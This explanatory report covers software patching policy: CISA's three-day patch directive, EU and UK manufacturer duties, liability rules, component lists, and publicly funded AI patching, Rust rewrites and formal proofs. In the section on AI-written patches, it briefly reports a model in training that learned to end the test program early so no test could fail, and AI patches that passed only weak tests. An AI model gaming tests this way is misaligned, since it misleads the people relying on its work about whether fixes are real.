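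The Chinese rules can also affect flaws that reach Gold Eagle. If the X-ray company sells its program in China, it may have to tell the Chinese ministry about the flaw within 48 hours of hearing from CERT/CC. The ministry could then know about the flaw for about six weeks before CERT/CC published it, while most American hospitals remained unaware of it. CERT/CC could not avoid this by withholding the report from the company, because the company needs to know about the flaw to patch it.

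## Patching deadlines, manufacturers' duties and liability

Unlike Gold Eagle's staff, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch. On 10 June 2026, it cut their deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days. The European Union has placed legal duties on software makers. The Biden administration wanted to go further in the United States by letting people harmed by insecure software sue its maker.

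### Three days for federal agencies

CISA set the three-day limit in *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that civilian executive branch agencies have to follow. The directive does not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. States, hospitals and companies don't have to follow it, though CISA encourages them to.

The directive replaced two earlier ones. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity flaws in systems connected to the internet, according to slides from CISA (2022). The second, from November 2021, set up the KEV catalog and usually gave agencies two or three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, regardless of how much control it would give an attacker.

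Under the new directive, an agency asks four questions about each flaw. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet? Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? Could attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Would they gain total or only partial control of the software? CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to find out which of its machines are exposed.

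The answers determine the deadline. This table rearranges the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people who must carry out the directive.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not in KEV | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
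| Exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that attackers have already broken in.

Suppose a benefits agency finds a flaw that would let attackers take over its public website automatically, though nobody has used it yet. The agency has three days to fix the flaw, or 60 days if it takes the site off the internet. A second flaw is in the word processor on the agency's laptops. Attackers are already using it to take over computers, but they can't automate the whole attack because somebody has to open a malicious file, so the agency has 14 days to fix it. A third flaw is in an X-ray server at a hospital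 run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. It would give an attacker total control, but the hospital can wait until the next upgrade to fix it because the server is on an internal network, there are no known attacks, and an attack works only if somebody loads a false image.

Summaries of the directive disagree about cases like the laptops. Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, gives a three-day deadline in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) for every flaw in the KEV catalog that allows total control. CERT/CC's table gives 14 days for these flaws unless the machine is exposed or attackers can automate the attack. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that flaws with three or more of the four attributes need a patch within three days, which fits the table.

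The X-ray result shows the directive's main risk. An attacker who enters an agency's network with a stolen password could move from machine to machine, as AI models did in AISI's tests, using flaws the agency has put off fixing until an upgrade that may be years away. CISA accepts this risk so that agencies can put more staff on urgent flaws.

CISA's early figures suggest that agencies could save a lot of time by fixing the most urgent flaws quickly and letting less urgent ones wait. At one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In the same proportions, an agency with 50,000 open flaws would have to fix 500 within three days and could put off 30,000.

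Butera expects agencies to manage this despite recent cuts to their budgets and staff, and said CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours for that reason. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Even if the share is only CISA's 1%, a few such flaws arriving each week would keep an agency constantly doing emergency patching. The share may also grow. As AI gets better at carrying out whole attacks, CISA will have to count more flaws as automatable, and the deadline for many of those on exposed machines will drop from 14 days to three.

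A patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so the most urgent cases also require a check for intruders. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance recommends that staff save the contents of a machine's memory before patching, because switching the machine off erases them. It also recommends that they start analysing the evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third. A small agency may find this harder than installing the patch.

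The deadlines become compulsory on 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, so there is no evidence yet of how well agencies meet them. In the PHP emergency, CISA gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with the flaws under attack (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). That was eight days after the patch came out, and AWS had seen attempts to use the flaws even before then. The weakness of deadlines that begin when a flaw enters the KEV catalog is that CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has attacked it. The new table avoids this only for flaws that are exposed, automatable and give total control, which have a three-day limit even before the first known attack.

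The directive will also affect some private companies, because agencies must review their agreements with contractors who run federal systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules compulsory by the same date.

### Whether earlier deadlines worked

CISA's own evidence supports the 2021 directive. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) reported that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies. It had fallen by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to meet the deadlines.

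The second group had the same catalog and received scans from CISA, so the difference is some evidence that an order achieves more than information alone. It is not conclusive, because the agencies also had a federal dashboard that showed their open flaws, and CISA did not publish the starting levels. If the agencies started much worse, they had more easy improvements to make. CISA told The Record that agencies' exposure to listed flaws reachable from the internet fell by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, although the catalog grew during that time.

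Bitsight (2024), an independent company that rates organisations' security from the outside, found that organisations fixed half of the listed flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But organisations have good reason to hurry when attackers are using a flaw, whatever the government orders. SC Media reported from the same study that organisations fixed listed flaws used in ransomware 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. It is more informative to compare how often different organisations met the same deadlines. Federal agencies were 63% more likely to meet them than organisations that did not have to, which met 40%. The agencies therefore met roughly 65% and missed about a third.

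Private industry shows similar signs. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications repaired critical flaws faster, and presumed that regulation was the reason. But those sectors differ from others in many ways, including how much they have to lose from an attack.

A December 2024 directive on cloud security settings had a much worse result. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that 88 of 102 agencies missed its June 2025 deadline and 78 had still not complied the following February, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). Missing a single required setting counted as failure, so some agencies may have come close. The inspector general blamed CISA's inability to enforce its directives. But agencies obeyed the 2021 directive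 on exploited flaws much more often, and it had no penalties either, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes, so the lack of penalties cannot be the whole explanation. Compliance may have been higher in 2021 partly because a patch is a single, well-defined task and CISA can often check from outside whether an agency has installed it.

### The EU's duties on manufacturers

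A patching deadline for users is of little use if the manufacturer has not released a patch. The US government's general advice to software makers on how quickly to patch exploited flaws is voluntary (CISA (2025)). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes similar but compulsory duties on makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems, wherever the makers are based. The act became law in December 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages.

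Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report attacks on flaws in their products to the authorities. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These rules also cover products that were on sale before the Act.

The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, which must be free except for some custom-made business products. They must support a product for as long as users can reasonably expect to use it, and for at least five years unless its normal life is shorter. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

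These later duties do not cover products sold before that date unless the maker substantially changes them, so the Act does little for old software already in hospitals. Medical devices have separate EU rules and fall outside the Act. A program that only stores X-ray images would probably come under the Act, while one that helps doctors diagnose would not.

Sistany objects that the reporting duty depends on an attack. In the original X-ray example, nobody attacked the flaw before the patch, so the company would have had nothing to report and could have left the flaw open for years without telling any authority. He adds that even the 2027 duties only require companies to have a procedure for handling flaws, not to fix any particular flaw before a release.

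The Act is stricter than Sistany suggests, because its design requirements bar products with known exploitable vulnerabilities from the market. But this requirement depends on a risk assessment that the manufacturer writes, and the manufacturer keeps the list of known flaws in its own files. Sistany argues more generally that a regulator can enforce a duty only if it has independent evidence of what the company knew. CISA's directive works because it relies on public CVE records, which don't include flaws a company has found and kept to itself.

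Requiring companies to report every flaw they find would close this gap, but it could also help attackers. China has a similar rule, with a 48-hour deadline, and it may have supplied the state's hackers with flaws to exploit. In 2023 dozens of security specialists warned that even the EU's narrower duty would give many government agencies access to unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or thieves could steal. The final EU law lets national authorities delay passing on sensitive reports in exceptional cases. Regulators could check on companies more safely by inspecting their records after a flaw has been fixed, or by auditing how long fixes take.

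### British and American law

Britain's product security law is narrower. Since April 2024, rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have required makers of connected consumer devices to stop using common default passwords, publish a contact for vulnerability reports and state how long they will provide security updates. The rules set no minimum period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one. They don't cover most business software, for which the government published a voluntary code of practice in 2025.

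Separate regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to take appropriate security measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend these duties to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers. The bill would put more pressure on the hospital in the X-ray example than on the company that wrote the program.

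In the United States, makers of new connected medical devices have stricter duties than most software companies. Since March 2023, before selling a device, they have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and patching vulnerabilities. As in Europe, the law does not apply to most devices already in use.

### How liability would work

Liability leaves enforcement to the victims, who can sue for their losses. These suits are hard to win in the United States because software licences usually exclude liability or limit it to the price of the product, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

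Under a negligence rule, a maker pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In the earlier cost example, skipping a $200,000 fix that would prevent an expected $500,000 of harm would be negligent. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm from a defect however careful it was. A safe harbour protects a maker that followed a list of good practices, even if a breach occurs.

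The table shows what each rule would do in that example, where a breach costs the company $5 million and others $20 million. It is based on the assumptions that the fix lowers the chance of a breach from 5% to 3% and that, under negligence, the company pays others only for breaches the fix would have prevented.

| Rule | Expected cost if the company skips the fix | Expected cost if it makes the fix | What it does |
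|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $250,000 | $350,000 | Skips it |
| Negligence | $650,000 | $350,000 | Makes it |
| Strict liability | $1,250,000 | $950,000 | Makes it |
| Safe harbour that does not require this fix | $250,000 | $350,000 | Skips it |

The fix saves the company $300,000 under either negligence or strict liability, so both rules make it equally attractive. After the fix, $600,000 of expected harm to others remains. The victims bear it under negligence, while under strict liability the company bears it and will probably raise its prices. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to take precautions that no court would notice were missing, such as a safer basic design.

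A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they follow a list of security practices. This gives them more certainty, but the list can become outdated. One written in 2024 would probably not mention scanning code with AI before a release. Ohio has offered a version of this protection since 2018 to businesses that suffer a data breach despite following a recognised security standard. Such laws mostly cover companies that hold data, not those that sell them software.

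Negligence liability may also discourage companies from looking for flaws. Sistany notes that cheap scanning produces a large written record of flaws that a company knew about and left open, which lawyers can demand in a lawsuit. Courts can counter this by treating a failure to look as negligent too. In 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. A failure to scan likewise becomes harder to defend as AI makes scanning cheaper.

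President Biden's national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from using contracts to escape all liability, and would create a safe harbour for those that develop software securely. Congress did not pass such a law. The Trump administration has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that federal agencies obtain a standard security declaration from the makers of software they use, and left agencies to decide what assurance they need.

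The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will be a broad test of strict liability. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can hold makers liable for failing to provide security updates. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If an attack on the X-ray server led to a patient's injury, the patient might be able to claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of cancelled appointments. The directive would also not cover most of the losses from an attack like NotPetya, because businesses bear them.

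### Lists of components

An organisation can only meet a patching deadline for software it knows it has. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax received a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free component for building websites. Its security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but nobody made sure they did, and a scan missed a system that still had the flaw. Attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million.

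A software bill of materials is meant to prevent this kind of failure. It lists a product's components and their versions in a machine-readable format. If the hospital had one for every product, it could search for the image library on the day a flaw became public.

The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to keep such a list, but the list only has to include the components they put in directly, not the components inside those. When Log4Shell became public in December 2021, Google found about 35,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java code, and more than 80% of them contained the flawed component indirectly. A list of only direct components would have missed it in most of those packages. Makers also only have to show the list to authorities that ask for it, so the hospital may never see it. US law requires makers of new connected medical devices to give the FDA a list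 too.

A complete list of components creates extra work, because a product may contain a flawed component without using the flawed part, and a hospital that receives an alert for every match could have hundreds to check. Makers can publish a statement on whether each flaw affects their product, so that customers don't each have to investigate it.

### Faulty and missing patches

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

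The update that caused the CrowdStrike outage contained new data for detecting attacks. It was not a patch for a vulnerability, and CrowdStrike was not trying to meet a government deadline, though opponents of short deadlines can cite the outage as an example of what a hurried update can do. The damage was so great because the update went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. Organisations can test an update in stages like this and still finish within three days.

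Patching deadlines are risky for systems that are hard to test. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) argues that when patches cause unforeseen problems, they damage the reputation of patching, so a deadline that leads to several failures could make people slower to install later patches.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and a breach would cost $5 million. Testing avoids an expected loss of $10,000, so delaying the patch to test it is worthwhile only if the delay raises the chance of a breach by less than 0.2 percentage points. The delay is probably worthwhile for the great majority of flaws, which nobody ever attacks, but probably not for an actively exploited flaw on a public website. This favours deadlines that vary with the risk, as CISA's now do, over a single short one.

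A software maker that could be sued for either a late patch or a broken one has good reason to pay for faster testing. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over a faulty update, putting its losses at about $500 million, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead.

Sometimes there is no patch to install. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the new federal timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch. Goldstein and colleagues explain that CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog only if there is a patch or some other way to reduce the danger, so this omission matters more for the exposed, automatable flaws outside the catalog that have a three-day limit. An agency can extend that limit to 60 days by taking the affected machine off the internet,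 but it may have to shut down a public service to do so.

### Paperwork and volunteers

Companies also complain that staff who fill in reports have less time to fix flaws. The EU's reporting duty will probably take up little of that time. CISA adds only a few hundred flaws a year to its catalog, across all manufacturers, so most companies will rarely have an attack to report. The documentation required from December 2027 will take more work, especially for small companies, which have to produce much of the same paperwork as large ones. A serious attack can also require separate reports under several EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for many of these reports.

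CISA's directive may reduce the work overall if 60% of flaws really can wait. But agencies now have to track which machines are exposed, and a change in how a machine is connected can alter its deadlines that same day. Tenable argues that people cannot do this by hand for thousands of machines. Tenable sells products that would automate the work, but its point is reasonable.

Liability could do more harm to volunteers. If the maintainer of the free image library could be sued over any of the two hundred products that use it, the sensible choice would be to stop publishing it. Open-source groups raised this objection in 2023, and European lawmakers changed the Cyber Resilience Act in response. The Act exempts volunteers who do not sell their software. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. The Product Liability Directive also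 exempts free software developed outside a business. A company that builds the library into a product is responsible for it, and under the Act the company must report any flaw it finds to the library's maintainer and share any fix it writes. That would reduce the free-riding on volunteers that a voluntary system allows.

The exemptions do not stop companies from passing their obligations on informally. In January 2022 a large company checking its exposure to Log4Shell sent the lead maintainer of curl a list of security questions to answer within 24 hours. Curl does not use the flawed component, and the company was not paying him. From 2027, thousands of manufacturers will have to check the free components in their products, and many will find it easiest to ask the volunteers who maintain them.

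None of these rules can be enforced for software whose maker has disappeared, because nobody is left for a regulator to fine or a patient to sue.

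## Publicly funded repair and replacement of old code

If the company that made an X-ray program has closed, someone else has to repair or replace the program, and the hospitals that use it may not be able to pay. A free software library maintained by one volunteer has much the same problem. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published two plans for using public money and AI to fix or replace old code. Operation Patchlight would have the government pay people to find and patch individual flaws, while the Great Refactor would have it pay for rewriting old libraries in a safer programming language.

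### Four ways to harden old code

An engineer patches the X-ray program by adding the missing check on image size. This fixes that flaw but leaves all the undiscovered ones in place.

Rewriting old code can remove a whole class of flaws. Much old software is in C or C++, which allow memory-safety flaws like the one in the X-ray program, while Rust, a newer language, is designed to prevent them. Rust's compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that could misuse memory, except in sections marked as unsafe. In a Rust version of the X-ray program, an image with a false size would probably crash the server without giving an attacker control of it. The Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, puts memory errors at about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They make up a much smaller share of all CVEs,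 partly because so much software is in other languages. A rewrite in Rust would have prevented Heartbleed, but not Log4Shell or the flaw that attackers used against Equifax, which were both in Java, a language that already protects memory.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never reading outside its own memory. A small separate program checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At $200,000 per person-year, that is about $460 per line of kernel code.

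The hospital can also isolate the server instead of changing its software.

| Method | Removes | Leaves | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One known flaw | All unknown flaws | Perhaps $3,000 a flaw | Minutes to write with AI, typically months to release |
| Rewrite | Nearly all memory errors | Faulty logic, wrong permissions, new mistakes | $1 to $1,000 a line, by different estimates | Years |
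| Prove | Every violation of the property proved | Anything the property does not cover | About $460 a line by hand for seL4 | 20 person-years by hand for seL4, much less with AI |
| Isolate | No flaws, but many routes to them | Attacks through permitted connections | Equipment, staff time, inconvenience | Days to months |

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences and gave the top grade only to memory-safe languages such as Rust. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. But Google got much of that improvement by writing new parts of Android in safer languages, which does not show that rewriting thirty-year-old libraries would work as well or cost as little.

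### DARPA's contest and the quality of AI-written patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic patching in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They therefore patched 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of those planted, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

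The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java. They patched none of the six in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, although they did about as well in C as in Java on the planted flaws. Six cases are too few to show that C is harder to patch, but much of the old code that public programmes would have to repair is written in C.

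DARPA's figure of $152 per task is the average cost of any success, which includes demonstrating that a flaw exists or correctly assessing somebody else's bug report as well as patching a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A real programme would probably pay less than that because it would not run seven systems on the same code, but it would also have to pay people to check the patches.

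Models have improved a lot since then. On a benchmark of real CVEs that Lbath and colleagues cite, several 2026 models fixed 80% to 84% of the flaws, and a cheap open-weight model did almost as well as OpenAI's. Results on software in use are harder to compare. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which patches code for the company's partners, had a rollback rate of 0.53%. That is a very good figure, but people roll back a patch when they notice it has broken something, so the rate can miss patches that close only part of a flaw and leave the software working. Human programmers make this mistake too. In one older study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

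Maintainers' decisions are a more independent measure. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme that sends reports and fixes to open-source projects. They also accepted every patch that PortGPT, an AI agent, had adapted for older versions of the Linux kernel. But adapting an existing fix is easier than writing a new one, because a person has already worked out what was wrong.

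Passing tests is weaker evidence that a patch works. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people patching with AI help, cites a finding that 31% of the AI patches that passed one popular benchmark did so only because its tests were weak. In one training run, a model rewarded for passing tests learned to end the test program early so that no test could fail. The study also cites a finding that Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. That finding is poor evidence about current models, but the problem of weak tests remains, and it is worst for old code whose original tests have disappeared.

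### Who checks the patches

A second model can do some of the checking. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an AI judge agreed with careful human readers on about 85% of patches. Suppose a model writes 1,000 patches, 800 of them correct, and the judge misjudges 15% of the good patches and 15% of the bad ones. It will reject 120 good patches and accept 680 good ones and 30 bad ones, so the share of bad patches will fall from 20% of those written to about 4% of those accepted. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patches, more of the bad ones will get through.

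For now, most projects still need a person to accept each change, and that person is often overloaded. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. According to Lbath and colleagues, 25% of the 1,871 reports that an outside security firm had reviewed first led to a fix, compared with 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers.

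Those percentages do not prove that outside review caused the difference, because the two groups may differ in age and severity. But other programmes have similar results. Google's Big Sleep sends a small number of carefully chosen reports, and 82 of the 87 flaws it reported were fixed. Syzbot, an automatic tool, has reported Linux kernel bugs in bulk since before language models could, and 26% were fixed within 90 days. Lbath and colleagues conclude that funders should pay for reviewing and patching flaws before they pay for finding more.

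Repairing this code need not be expensive. About 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic reported had no known patch. If an experienced engineer needed two days to check, repair and release each one, the work would take about 40 person-years and cost $8 million at $200,000 a year. If each took ten days, it would cost about $40 million. Finding engineers who know 680 different projects, and persuading the maintainers to accept their changes, would be harder. A volunteer cannot safely accept a stranger's changes just because the government pays for them. The easiest solution would be for funders to pay the maintainers, or people the maintainers choose.

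### Operation Patchlight

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, asks the US government in *Operation Patchlight* to pay for this kind of work. He proposes $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years from government, philanthropy and industry, plus in-kind contributions from AI companies.

| Money | Who would receive it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026, $1 billion in 2027 | Non-profit organisations that secure open-source code | Finding flaws with AI, writing patches, and paying people to inspect both |
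| $1 billion in quick grants | Companies and non-profits | Building AI tools for operators of critical infrastructure |
| At least $1 billion a year for five years in free or cheap AI, at list prices | Makers of tools that operators already use | Running those tools |

The government would ask the companies to give maintainers early access to each new generation of models. It could offer favours in return, such as faster approval of data centre sites. CISA, or another body acting for it, would run a light accreditation process to decide which toolmakers get the free AI. For the open-source work, Brundage would build on Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that pays for security work and has a system for sorting flaws.

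The second half of the plan is for people like a utility's only technician. Each would get an AI assistant that works through ordinary email and chat, suggests how to change local software when a new patch conflicts with it, and writes the documentation. Brundage argues that companies selling security software neglect these customers because they are poor and scattered, and that upfront grants would make the market worth entering.

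Repairing the outstanding flaws that Anthropic has reported might cost $8 million to $40 million. Brundage's budget for open-source work looks generous by comparison, but Anthropic searched only 680 projects, and continuing searches will find more flaws. The larger uncertainty is whether non-profits could spend the money that fast. Brundage puts Alpha-Omega's past funding in the low millions of dollars a year or less, and any organisation that has to hire scarce specialists would find it hard to absorb a tenfold increase in a single year.

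By early December 2026 the government had apparently funded nothing on this scale. President Trump's June order mentions grants for AI security tools but came with no new money. AI companies have met part of the need by offering free use of their models. However, as The Next Web (2026) wrote in an article about Anthropic's fund for open-source projects, "Credits are not maintainers." Such credits don't help a project that has nobody to run the model.

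The finalists in DARPA's contest agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied the technology to infrastructure software. In May 2026, OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS, a project for such systems, as an early-stage project (OpenSSF 2026).

### Rewriting a hundred million lines

Bradley and Sastry want a focused research organisation, a non-profit with one technical goal and a fixed lifetime, to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. The work would cost about $100 million over five years. DARPA, the National Science Foundation or a new joint programme would provide $50 million to $75 million, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would contribute 30% to 40% of the total. A board with members from the NSA, CISA, the Defense Department and industry would advise on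 targets. Federal purchasing rules would then favour memory-safe software to encourage use of the new libraries.

The plan is worth the money only if AI makes rewriting code extremely cheap. It budgets $1 a line. In a keynote talk, DARPA's Wallach (2026) quoted an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary code, since the seL4 team wrote a complete proof for less than half as much per line, but the gap between the budget and the likely cost is still enormous.

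Bradley and Sastry estimate the savings at about $2 billion, so the plan would break even at $20 a line. They assume that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw causes $4.8 million of damage. The average flaw then costs

$3,000 + 0.005 × $4.8 million = $27,000.

To save $2 billion, the rewrite would have to prevent about 74,000 memory flaws, or one for every 1,350 lines. That is a lot, given that about 90,000 CVEs of every kind were published for all the world's software in the first ten months of 2026. However, a flaw in a popular library can harm thousands of organisations, so $4.8 million may be far too low for the worst cases. If the programme cost $100 million, it would pay for itself by preventing only about 3,700 flaws.

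Checking the new code may cost more than writing it. The plan reserves about 70% of the budget for staff, enough for perhaps 50 people over five years. To check every line themselves, each would have to read about 1,800 lines every working day. Bradley and Sastry therefore rely on automatic checks that the new library behaves like the old one, with experts as a last layer of review.

DARPA funds research on automatic translation through its TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme. One team is developing a tool that combines language models with formal methods to verify that a translation matches the original, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes another tool, which its developers have tried on several open-source projects. They use a language model to translate the code but not to choose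 the overall strategy, and they aim for a safe, correct translation before any attempt to improve the design. Bradley and Sastry would translate and redesign at the same time where that seems appropriate. This could make the code easier to maintain, but a redesigned library is harder to compare with the original piece by piece.

Published translations are still small. daily.dev, summarising an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, puts the limit of reliable translation at about 5,000 lines with human oversight. Lbath and colleagues also found no translation to safe Rust longer than a few thousand lines. Current models can probably do more than these results suggest. But at 5,000 lines each, covering 100 million lines would take 20,000 separate translations, and somebody would have to get each one into the products that use the old library. The Great Refactor also still had to secure the $100 million,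 according to the daily.dev summary.

Conventional rewriting, in which people choose a few important programs and replace them one by one, has advanced further. Prossimo, a non-profit project that pays for memory-safe replacements, reports that its version of sudo became the default in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, in late 2025. Sudo lets a user act as administrator, so a flaw in it can be very serious. Prossimo also planned a memory-safe replacement for a program that looks up internet addresses, to be in production use by mid-2026. Tarakiyee explains in *On Rust, Memory Safety, and Open Source Infrastructure* that Germany's government pays for some work of this kind through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which supports several memory-safety projects.

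Ubuntu's experience also supports the objection that rewrites bring new mistakes. In October 2025 an error in another rewritten tool, which reports dates, stopped some Ubuntu machines from checking for updates automatically. In November the new sudo's developers fixed two security flaws that Rust could not have prevented, because neither was a memory error. Old programs often contain decades of corrections for unusual cases, and a programmer who starts again may not know why those corrections were made.

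The usual reply is that a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences, which AI makes easier. This catches mistakes only in the cases somebody thinks to try. The old version's faults also show up as expected behaviour, so a person has to decide which ones to keep. Releasing the new version to a few users first would limit the damage from anything the comparison misses. Keeping the old code also leaves flaws in place, so a rewrite should be judged by whether its new mistakes are fewer and less dangerous than the memory errors it removes.

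### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this removes the main obstacle to formal verification, the years of expert work it used to require.

The procedure starts from a fuzz harness, a short program that many open-source projects already have, which feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's system combines the harness and library into one complete program and automatically generates a mathematical statement that this program never crashes. Claude then tries to prove the statement. If it finds a real bug, it patches the library and starts again. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which nobody reads. Kleppmann (2025)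 explains in *Prediction* that this is acceptable because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the model sometimes produces nonsense.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some of these bugs need an input of tens of megabytes, so random testing would hardly ever reach them. This is impressive given that verifying one small kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. But the seL4 proof is much stronger, because it shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs show only that one test program always ends normally for any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

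*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this can miss. Its made-up library lets a program open a file, read part of it and close it. The harness reads once, and a proof that the harness never crashes is correct. But the library's rules also allow a program to read twice from the same file, and doing so can make the library read past the end of its data. Similarly, Claude could prove that the image library never fails when a test reads one picture, even though the hospital's program fails whenever it reads a series of them.

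The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a chip design that few servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that most people run these libraries on other chips and with a different standard library. Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete program on x86, the design in most servers and PCs, but the proof assumes one specific processor and is an early research result. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof covers only the patched version, so it will apply to the software in hospitals only if the maintainers accept the patch and the hospitals update.

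Some of the proofs go further. A few harnesses, for example, test that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, so a proof that they never fail also proves this. According to the Russian software news site OpenNET (2026), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows the published standard. That proof is closer to what the seL4 team did.

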